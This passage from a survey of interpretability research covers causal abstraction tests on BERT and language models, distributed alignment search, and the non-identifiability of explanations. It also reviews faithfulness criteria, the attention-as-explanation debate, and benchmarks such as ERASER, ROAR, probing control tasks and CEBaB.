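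The vector may also just identify the word. Suppose the base goes from "pug" to "dog" and the source from "dog" to "poodle". With the vector for "poodle" inserted, BERT would compare "pug" with "poodle" and should answer "neutral", because neither is a kind of the other. The algorithm also gives "neutral", because the swap reverses the relation. When words are closely related, a vector that identifies only the word can therefore give the same result as one that encodes the relation.

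Geiger and colleagues see the narrow range of words in the largest group as encouraging, because the words form "a coherent semantic space" rather than a random sample. They also point out that BERT might match the algorithm on larger subsets, because they exhaustively tested only one location and their search could have missed bigger groups. They add that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and that whole vectors might be too coarse a unit.

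These are good reasons not to treat the result as a failure. But they would apply equally to a network that did not use the algorithm, so a researcher who accepts them can hardly ever reject an algorithm. The experiment shows that, for small families of examples, something at this location affects BERT's answer in the way the algorithm requires, which is not enough to show that BERT runs the algorithm.

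### Sentences with several quantifiers

The 2021 study used a much harder inference task, in which both sentences could contain quantifiers, adjectives, adverbs and negation. In one pair, the first sentence states that every baker happily eats some stale bread, and the second that some angry baker does not eat some bread. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences, working from smaller phrases to larger ones. For this pair, it would find that "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread", then combine this with the negation and the two subjects to reach "contradiction".

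Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts compared a BERT model with 88.5% test accuracy to an LSTM with 46.3%. At each location, they tested the million ordered pairs formed from 1,000 examples and measured the largest subset on which all the swaps agreed. This improved on the first study, which had settled on one location before testing it fully. BERT matched parts of the algorithm, while the LSTM showed no such structure.

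The LSTM's result shows that the test can come out negative. But the LSTM is a weak control because it gets most answers wrong, so it was unlikely to match an algorithm that is always correct. A better control would be a network that is as accurate as BERT but solves the task differently.

The size of the largest subset is also an awkward measure because two locations with equal rates of agreement can score differently. A single wrong swap between two examples prevents them from being in the same subset. If the errors all involve a few examples, the search can drop those and keep a large subset, but the same number of errors spread evenly would leave a much smaller one.

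### Comparison with probes and integrated gradients

Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts argued that swaps combine two kinds of evidence that other methods provide separately: what a representation contains, which a probe can show, and whether the network uses it. For the second kind, they considered integrated gradients, a widely used way of scoring inputs or neurons. It moves the values gradually from a neutral baseline x′ to their actual values x and adds up how strongly the output F responds to each one along the way:

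IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

The result is a causal measure of how much neuron i contributed to the output, but it does not say what the neuron represents.

To show this, they built small networks on which these methods mislead. The adder shows how this can happen. Suppose one neuron computes x + y, but the output is computed only from other neurons that carry x, y and z separately. A probe would read the partial sum perfectly from the first neuron. Yet inserting that neuron's value from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) would leave the output at 6, showing that the network does not use it.

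Suppose two networks each add the values of two neurons, A and B. In the first network, A holds x + y and B holds z. In the second, A holds z and B holds x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), all four neurons have the value 3, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each of them a score of 3. Replacing A's value with its value from (4, 5, 6) changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12 in the first network and 6 + 3 = 9 in the second, so the swap distinguishes the networks.

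Networks designed to mislead a method can prove only that the method can fail, not how often it fails on networks trained in the usual way. A researcher who collected gradient scores on many inputs could also have distinguished the two adders. The argument about probes has stronger evidence, because in the 2020 study probes found the word relation in 34 of 36 locations in a real model. Later work showed that researchers can also construct cases in which swaps mislead.

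### From measuring agreement to training for it

Researchers soon replaced subset size with interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that outputs "true" only if its inputs p and q are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it has two hidden values:

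h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores p in one place and q in another, and the researchers matched these to h₁ and h₂. If p comes from the source (true, false), where h₁ is 0.45, and q comes from the base (false, true), where h₂ is 0.5, both are true and the algorithm outputs "true". But the network outputs "false", because 0.45 + 0.5 is 0.95.

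Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%. Like ordinary accuracy, this figure needs to be compared with a baseline. The algorithm outputs "false" after three-quarters of the swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

A single training step on the failed swap raised the network's score to 100%. Interchange intervention training extends this to many swaps, training the network to give the algorithm's output after each one as well as to perform the ordinary task. If the training error on all possible swaps reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

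Geiger and colleagues applied this to BERT on the multiply quantified sentences. When they stored the phrase relation at layer 6 or later, both ordinary and interchange accuracy came close to 100%. They also trained a version of BERT on extra sentences made by exchanging phrases between examples, which did the task equally well but had very low interchange accuracy at the same places.

The LSTM could not provide this comparison, which shows that a network can solve the task without matching the algorithm where the researchers expect it to. The second BERT may still have used that algorithm and stored the phrase relation elsewhere.

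The training can also help a network with unfamiliar inputs. In a task about following written commands in a grid, the share of perfect answers rose from 41.7% to 65.7% on new combinations involving size, but only from 0% to 0.3% on movements in a new direction. The method produces a network whose workings are partly known. To explain a network that someone else has already trained, researchers need to find a match between the network and an algorithm without changing the network.

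### Learning where the variables are

The early studies tested whole vectors or fixed groups of neurons. But a network may spread one variable over many neurons, each of which also helps store other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can make such tests miss an algorithm.

In their example, another network computes whether p and q are both true, but it first rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees:

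h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). If h₁ holds p, inserting its source value should produce "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false". If the researcher instead rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, swaps the first number and rotates the result forward, the network answers "true" here and in every other case where it should. The network follows the algorithm even though no single neuron holds p.

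Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The network's weights stay fixed while the method learns a set of directions, written as the columns of a matrix B. It then replaces only the part of the base representation h_b that lies along those directions:

h_new = h_b + B Bᵀ (h_s − h_b)

Here h_s is the source representation. The method adjusts B until the outputs after these partial swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, the researcher must choose the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number too, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

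Geiger and colleagues used the method to revisit the task with word entailment and negation. The 2020 study had found agreement on subsets, but they found directions with 100% interchange accuracy for the relation between the two words. They could then break this apparent relation down into two parts, each identifying one of the words. BERT was storing the two words, from which a later step could draw a conclusion such as "the first word is more specific", rather than storing the conclusion itself.

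A perfect score was therefore possible whether the representation held the relation between the two words or only the words themselves. A swap that carries over both words also carries over their relation, so it will pass any test that concerns only the relation. A small network trained to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation (both equal or both unequal) also scored 100%, but its representations of "equal" could not be broken down into the items, so it had computed the relation itself.

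Like ablation and erasure, the partial swaps can create combinations of values that no input produces. For example, a swap in the first "true and true" network can combine h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.5, which never occur together otherwise. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem, which affects both learned alignments and simpler swaps.

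### A general theory

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues developed the definition into a general theory. The theory gives interchange accuracy a formal meaning as a measure of approximate abstraction, and it treats LIME, mediation analysis, concept erasure and the estimation of concept effects as special cases. On this view, the methods differ mainly in which interventions they use and how detailed an algorithm they test. The simplest algorithm might have one concept, one output and an arrow between them, while a more detailed one has several intermediate steps.

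The common framework makes studies easier to compare, but any weakness in its definition of abstraction affects a whole family of methods. That definition turned out to depend heavily on how researchers are allowed to match a network with an algorithm.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation between a network's values and an algorithm's variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs give different internal values, and that the values at each layer can lead to every possible output.

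These conditions suggest why the result holds. If every input leaves a distinct trace in the network, a sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from that trace and compute the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network never computed them. After a swap, it can convert the altered variables back into whichever internal values produce the required output. The match then comes from the translation and is not evidence about how the network works.

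Sutter and colleagues also produced such matches in practice, using prompts with two names, like the one about Mary and John, and flexible translations learned by neural networks. Language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that picks the right name. So did the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. On the equality task, random networks could reach over 80% accuracy. The flexible translations also removed the differences between layers seen in the earlier results, where some layers had been easier to match than others.

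A random network can't have learned an algorithm for choosing names, so these matches are false positives. Researchers could correct for them with a baseline similar to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, by applying an equally flexible translation to an untrained copy of the network and counting only how much better the trained network matches the algorithm.

One finding supports this approach. As the Pythia models trained, simpler translations became enough for a perfect match. This indicated a change in the networks that the accuracy of the most flexible translation could not reveal.

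The theorem doesn't apply to linear translations, so it doesn't undermine most published results, provided the networks store their variables linearly. Small recurrent networks sometimes don't, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was yet known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. The linear restriction is therefore a reasonable working assumption, though researchers who look only for linear representations are unlikely to find nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because researchers may miss real structure if they allow only strict translations, and may find structure that isn't there if they allow flexible ones.

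### Several explanations for one network

More than one algorithm can fit the same network, even with simple translations. Suppose the adding network passes x, y and z through three separate neurons and adds them at the end. Swapping the values of the first two neurons together between inputs has the same effect as changing x + y, so the algorithm (x + y) + z is an abstraction of the network. Swapping the values of the last two has the same effect as changing y + z, so x + (y + z) is an abstraction too. Both algorithms match the network on every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither partial sum.

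*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds the same kind of ambiguity in small trained networks, where several incompatible algorithms passed the causal tests and a single algorithm could be matched with several locations. Perfect interchange accuracy shows that an algorithm is consistent with the tested swaps, but not that it is the only such algorithm.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence doesn't determine a single explanation, and regards it as the common cause of many failures in the field. It recommends tests that can distinguish between the candidate explanations, and a set of candidates flexible enough to fit the network without containing many that fit equally well.

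Researchers rarely discuss the assumptions that would rule out the alternatives. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, although the papers often presented measures such as alignment or ablation effects as support for causal claims. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result can't be used to estimate a rate for the field, but a second check of 30 papers by two people also suggested that such discussion is rare.

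The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting what the network will do after the tested kinds of swap, because any algorithm that matches can be used. But showing that the network computes x + y and not y + z requires a test on which the two give different results. For the network with three separate neurons, swapping one neuron at a time would show that it treats the numbers individually.

### Negation in language models of 2026

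Tests have since become much stricter. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), for example, returns to negation and studies two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, without further training. Each prompt gives one or three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model must answer whether the claim is true, false or unknown.

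The proposed algorithm first checks whether any assumption describes the same event as the claim. If none does, the answer is "unknown". If one does, the algorithm compares their polarities (whether each affirms or denies the event). The answer is "true" if the polarities match and "false" if they don't.

Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for four variables in the algorithm, with 64 directions for each. They learned the directions from 700 events and tested them on 150 others, so they did not have to search for a favourable subset afterwards. They also designed swaps on which competing explanations would give different outputs. For example, in some swaps the source's own answer was the wrong one for the base, which exposes a representation that merely carries the answer across. The score for each variable is its accuracy on the hardest of these controls:

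| Variable, at the end of the claim | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Whether the events match | 90.7% | 88.4% |

Taking the lowest score makes it much harder for a variable to pass because it resembles another. It also showed that, just before the answer, the score for the claim's polarity in Qwen3-8B fell to 13.3%, while the score for agreement stayed at 99.3%. This is what one would expect if the model combined the two polarities early and passed on the result. To check that the models needed these directions, the researchers scrambled them. Accuracy fell by 36 to 60 percentage points more than when they scrambled 64 random directions.

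To test whether the variables work together, they inserted both a match from one source and a polarity relation from another into prompts where no event matched. Qwen3-8B then gave the required "true" or "false" in 98.5% and 92.3% of cases. Inserting either one alone worked in at most 2.8% of cases.

Another control revealed a failure that an average would have hidden. The researchers took the directions for agreement between polarities and inserted values from prompts where the events did not match into prompts where they did. When the source had the opposite relation, the answer reversed in over 99% of cases, as it should. When the source had the same relation, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The near-perfect score in the first condition therefore meant little, because the answer nearly always changed whether or not it should have.

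The learned directions also worked for other wordings. Doan and colleagues had learned them only from sentences with "did not", but the directions still scored at least 98.3% when a swap replaced "did not" with another form such as "failed to". On 620 examples from a standard inference dataset, swaps moved the models towards the correct choice between "true" and "false" 84% to 95% of the time.

Doan and colleagues say that their method finds directions with causal effects, "not unique intrinsic variables". The directions for their most successful variable may encode whether the polarities agree or simply the model's decision, because when the events match, agreement always means "true" and disagreement always means "false". Swaps between matching and non-matching prompts could have distinguished these possibilities, but those were the swaps that failed. The 2020 study of BERT left the same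 question open.

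## Criteria and tests for a faithful explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may accept a prediction that the model made for reasons other than those given.

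Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparisons with answers that people have marked as correct, because a faithful explanation of a mistake may look wrong. Even an explanation that helps people do their work can be unfaithful. For example, a tool could highlight random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the model only when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning.

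### Assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests of faithfulness:

- **Model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- **Prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations of such decisions differ.
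- **Linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Researchers can then test a ranking of words by deleting them.

None of these assumptions holds in general. Two networks can compute x + y + z and get the same total even if one adds x and y first and the other adds y and z first. The words in "not bad" don't contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumptions without defending them and leave their validity for later discussion.

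They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a thorough search will find an input on which it fails. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. This is sensible, but it requires a scale for measuring faithfulness, which they left other researchers to choose.

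### The dispute over attention

The need for agreed tests became obvious in 2019, when researchers argued over whether attention weights explain predictions. Most of the models in dispute were simpler than Transformers. An LSTM computed a vector h_t for each word, and a single attention layer gave each vector a weight α_t. The weights summed to 1, and the classifier used the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text, which suggested that the brightest words caused the prediction.

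Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the effect of leaving it out. On IMDb reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the words in the same order. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

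Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the vectors h_t fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one scathing review, the model had attended mostly to "waste". The search shifted the attention to words such as "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, still clearly negative. They concluded that a heat map of the weights can't show why a model made a prediction if completely different weights would have given the same prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where changing the weights did change positive predictions, probably because a few words were decisive.

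*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested attention weights by setting some to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the predicted class stayed the same. Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the class changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by gradient. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. For models without such an encoder, the two orders worked about equally well.

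Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any network would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 weights, which the classifier reduces to a single number, so it is to be expected that many settings give the same result. The existence of another explanation also does not make the original one false.

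Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. When they made all the attention weights equal, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped both news datasets from the rest of the study, since changing the weights in a layer the model doesn't need proves little. They also trained networks that differed only in their random starting values. On negative diabetes cases, these networks attended to quite different words, which made the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace had found there less remarkable.

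Next, they trained a whole network, a, to imitate the predictions of an ordinary network, b, while attending to different words. For each text, its loss was

L = d(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ D(α_a, α_b)

where d is the distance between the predictions, D is the divergence between the two sets of weights, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. The alternatives were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, but they existed. On IMDb, one such network scored 0.906, about the same as the original, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a measure that can't exceed about 0.69.

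Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation, and trained that model to classify the texts. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
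| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were the best guide on three of the four tasks and almost tied on the fourth, so they are clearly not arbitrary. This shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not how the LSTM used those words. A network that relied on an odd pattern could have faithful attention weights that were useless to another model. The network trained to attend differently is a separate model, and its weights may describe its own calculation well. Its existence shows that accurate predictions don't determine where a network attends, but not that the original heat map was wrong.

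The choice of task also limited the debate. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that translation models get much worse when all attention weights are equal, while random attention weights hardly affect text classification. Results from classifiers may therefore not apply to models that depend on attention.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that attention can't provide causal explanations at all. They adopt the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation requires surgical interventions that change one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant. In their view, researchers can't intervene on attention this way because it depends on the layers before it and works together with them. They recommend that researchers look to non-causal kinds of explanation, such as those based on mathematical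 structure.

This objection goes too far, because an intervention is supposed to cut a variable off from its usual causes. Jain and Wallace did that when they set the weights and left every h_t unchanged. Variables between the weights and the prediction need to stay constant only if the researcher wants just the direct effect. The objection is stronger against claims about words. An LSTM mixes information from the whole text into each vector, so changing the weight at "waste" tests the vector at that position, not the word. This would also explain why attention did better in models without such mixing.

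Training can reduce the mixing problem. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), making all attention weights equal lowered an ordinary model's score on newsgroup posts by 9.8 points. It lowered the score of a model also trained to predict masked words by 76.3 points, which shows that this model's predictions depended far more on where it attended.

Researchers now routinely intervene on attention on its own. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) describes models that answer some questions about images correctly only after extra hidden reasoning steps. It removes these steps and changes only how attention is spread over the image, keeping total attention constant. Even an "oracle" distribution recovered only 49% to 60% of the correct answers lost without the steps, so attention accounted for part of their benefit.

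The effect of an attention weight also depends on the vector it multiplies. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) examines a Transformer in which words gave 99.3% of their attention to the first token when the layer was supposed to add nothing, because that token's vector was close to zero. A heat map would show this token as by far the most important, although it contributed almost no content. Its role was to take up unneeded attention, and redirecting that attention to other tokens changed the output considerably because their vectors weren't close to zero.

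### Scoring explanations by deletion

Heat maps and other word scores can also be compared by deleting the words they rank highest. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into a benchmark with seven datasets, in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. If m(x) is the probability that a model gives to its predicted class on text x, and r is the passage that an explanation selects, their two measures are

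comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation selects "the acting is superb". If removing those words lowers the probability to 0.20, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.70. If keeping only those words lowers it to 0.88, sufficiency is the drop of 0.02. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness. Despite the name, it should have low sufficiency, because the selected words should be enough to reproduce the prediction.

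Some methods score every word instead of selecting a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They scored three methods on film reviews, using the same BERT-based classifier:

| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
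| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both deletion measures but agreed with people only slightly better than random scores did. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness was even wider for articles about clinical trials, where attention scored 0.506 for agreement with people, against 0.014 for random scores, but deleting the words it ranked highest had no effect. The classifier performed poorly on these articles, with an F1 score of 0.429, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

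LIME does well on the deletion measures partly because it fits its word scores to the results of random deletions, which is nearly the same experiment the benchmark uses to evaluate it. Deletion also misses words when others in the text support the same prediction. If a review praises both the acting and the script, removing either piece of praise may leave the prediction unchanged, and an explanation that correctly names one of them would then get a comprehensiveness of zero.

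DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to models that first select a passage and then classify the text from that passage alone. They regard such models as faithful by construction, as long as the selector and classifier are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want evidence of faithfulness because the selector could, in principle, do most of the classification and encode the result in its choice of passage. A reader would then learn very little from the passage about why the model produced that label.

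### Retraining after deletion

A classifier may change its prediction on a truncated review, such as "The plot is thin, but", just because the text is odd. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be in an image classifier. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour cut the classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held enough information to recognise most objects, so most of the original fall came from the images being unfamiliar.

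ROAR (remove and retrain) tests an importance method by using it to rank the pixels in every training and test image. It replaces the highest-ranked fraction of pixels in each image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested the effect of retraining a model after deleting features, using artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative. The features were deleted in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made this ranking look reasonable. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone. On real images, three popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings.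 Two methods that combined many noisy estimates did much better.

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar input, but the test then measures a different network from the one being explained. The new network may have learned to use something else, as in the 2016 experiments by Li and colleagues, and ROAR would then give a faithful ranking a low score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend testing several levels of deletion.

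The deletions can also reveal the correct label. If a method blanks out exactly the pixels that show a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further bias related to how blurry an importance map is, and describes the choice of metric as still contentious. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to generate 540 altered image datasets and repeat the training five times.

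### Control tasks and useless properties

To measure how much a probe simply memorises, the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a pretrained LSTM that preceded BERT:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
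|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but making them much smaller did. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

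Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although other evidence suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using a probe, and reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe.

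Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to test for other shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline for probing. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a model will find the answer when given an internal state from a written chain of reasoning. Earlier states lead to the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

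Ravichander and colleagues controlled the network's training instead of the probe's. They used one dataset of past-tense sentences, one in which all subjects were singular and one in which all objects were singular. They tested four network designs on each of the three properties, and in all 12 comparisons probe accuracy was within 2.7 points of that for networks trained on ordinary sentences. In one design, for instance, the two accuracies for subject number were 78.8% and 79.5%, with chance at 50%. They kept the key words in the probe's training and test sets separate, so memorised words can't explain these results. Networks trained on artificial data also encoded properties that were pure noise for their task.

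These datasets don't guarantee that the true effect of a property is zero, even if the property was of no use to the network in training. For example, training only on past-tense sentences doesn't teach a network to ignore tense, so its predictions might change on a present-tense sentence.

### Planted shortcuts and known mechanisms

Researchers can also train a network to rely on a known feature, then check whether an explanation identifies it. Suppose they add the invented word "zorp" to some training reviews and label them all positive. If the trained classifier classifies a scathing review as positive with "zorp" and negative without it, a faithful explanation of the positive prediction should rank "zorp" near the top. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's test with "However" worked this way.

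In 2021, Bastings and colleagues turned planted shortcuts into a general test for word-scoring methods. They planted several kinds of shortcut in LSTMs and BERT, and some popular methods did badly even on the simplest ones. They recommended repeating the test for each new combination of model and task, much as Jacovi and Goldberg had suggested treating faithfulness as specific to a setting.

A planted word shows what the network responds to, but not how it computes the response. To test explanations of that computation, researchers need networks whose steps they know. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a Transformer. The network carries out the program by design, so researchers can check the components a method finds against the known ones. However, compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, so a method that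 succeeds on them may fail on an ordinary model.

InterpBench (2024) is a set of test networks trained to follow known algorithms, using a stricter form of interchange intervention training. Their weights look more like those of ordinary models. But the researchers still choose the algorithms, which are small, and training for one clear algorithm may not produce the redundancy and overlap that make other networks hard to explain.

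### What the tests can certify

Different tests can give the same explanation conflicting results. Suppose a classifier predicts the sentiment of a film review only from the rating at the end, as Ross and colleagues suspected of theirs, and an explanation correctly highlights "7/10". If people marked the praise in the review instead, the explanation will score badly for agreement with them. It will score well on comprehensiveness, because removing the rating changes the prediction. ROAR may give it a low score, because a new classifier trained on reviews without ratings can learn to use the praise. If researchers had planted the rating, they would know that the explanation was right, but only about this shortcut in this classifier.

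Deleting words without retraining the model is the most relevant of these tests for a claim that a particular model relied on those words, provided that the edited text remains natural. Checking whether a method recovers a known mechanism gives better evidence about the method, because only this test includes the correct answer. Agreement with people does not measure faithfulness, although it may affect whether anyone can use the explanation.

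A model's sensitivity to a change also doesn't show what the changed part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates causal relevance from causal role, using an example from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden change upsets the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect does not measure what the region itself contributes. The paper recommends that researchers state which operation they think a component performs and test predictions that would fail if it did something else.

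## Comparing methods against the same known effects

The causal methods of 2020 were hard to rank because each paper measured something different:

| Method | Model and task | Outcome | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | GPT-2, predicting pronouns | Change in a ratio of probabilities | How much of an edit's effect passes through a component? |
| Amnesic probing | BERT, predicting words | Loss of accuracy | Does the model get worse without a concept? |
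| CausaLM | BERT, classifying moods and reviews | Sum of absolute changes in probabilities | How far do predictions move without a concept? |
| Interchange interventions | BERT, judging entailment | Size of the largest matching subset | Does a representation act like a step in an algorithm? |

These outcomes have no common scale, and some of the methods could not be compared even with one because they answer different questions. But INLP and CausaLM can be compared, since both estimate how a prediction changes when a concept is removed. Feder and colleagues argued that such comparisons required datasets in which researchers could change one feature of a text and check each method's estimate. Their own datasets relied on templates and deleted adjectives, and they planned to build richer ones.

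### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

In 2022, Abraham and colleagues released *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten. CausaLM's poor results on it are unlikely to reflect bias against the method, since two of its creators, Feder and Reichart, worked on the benchmark.

Crowd workers rewrote 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable to make one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, while keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts.

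Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value. The rewriting still added some noise, since two workers who made the same change to the same review did not always produce texts with the same rating, though the ratings were usually within one star of each other.

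An edit pair is two versions of a review that differ in only one aspect label. Abraham and colleagues trained their classifiers on only one version of each review, so the classifiers couldn't learn an aspect's effect from the differences between versions.

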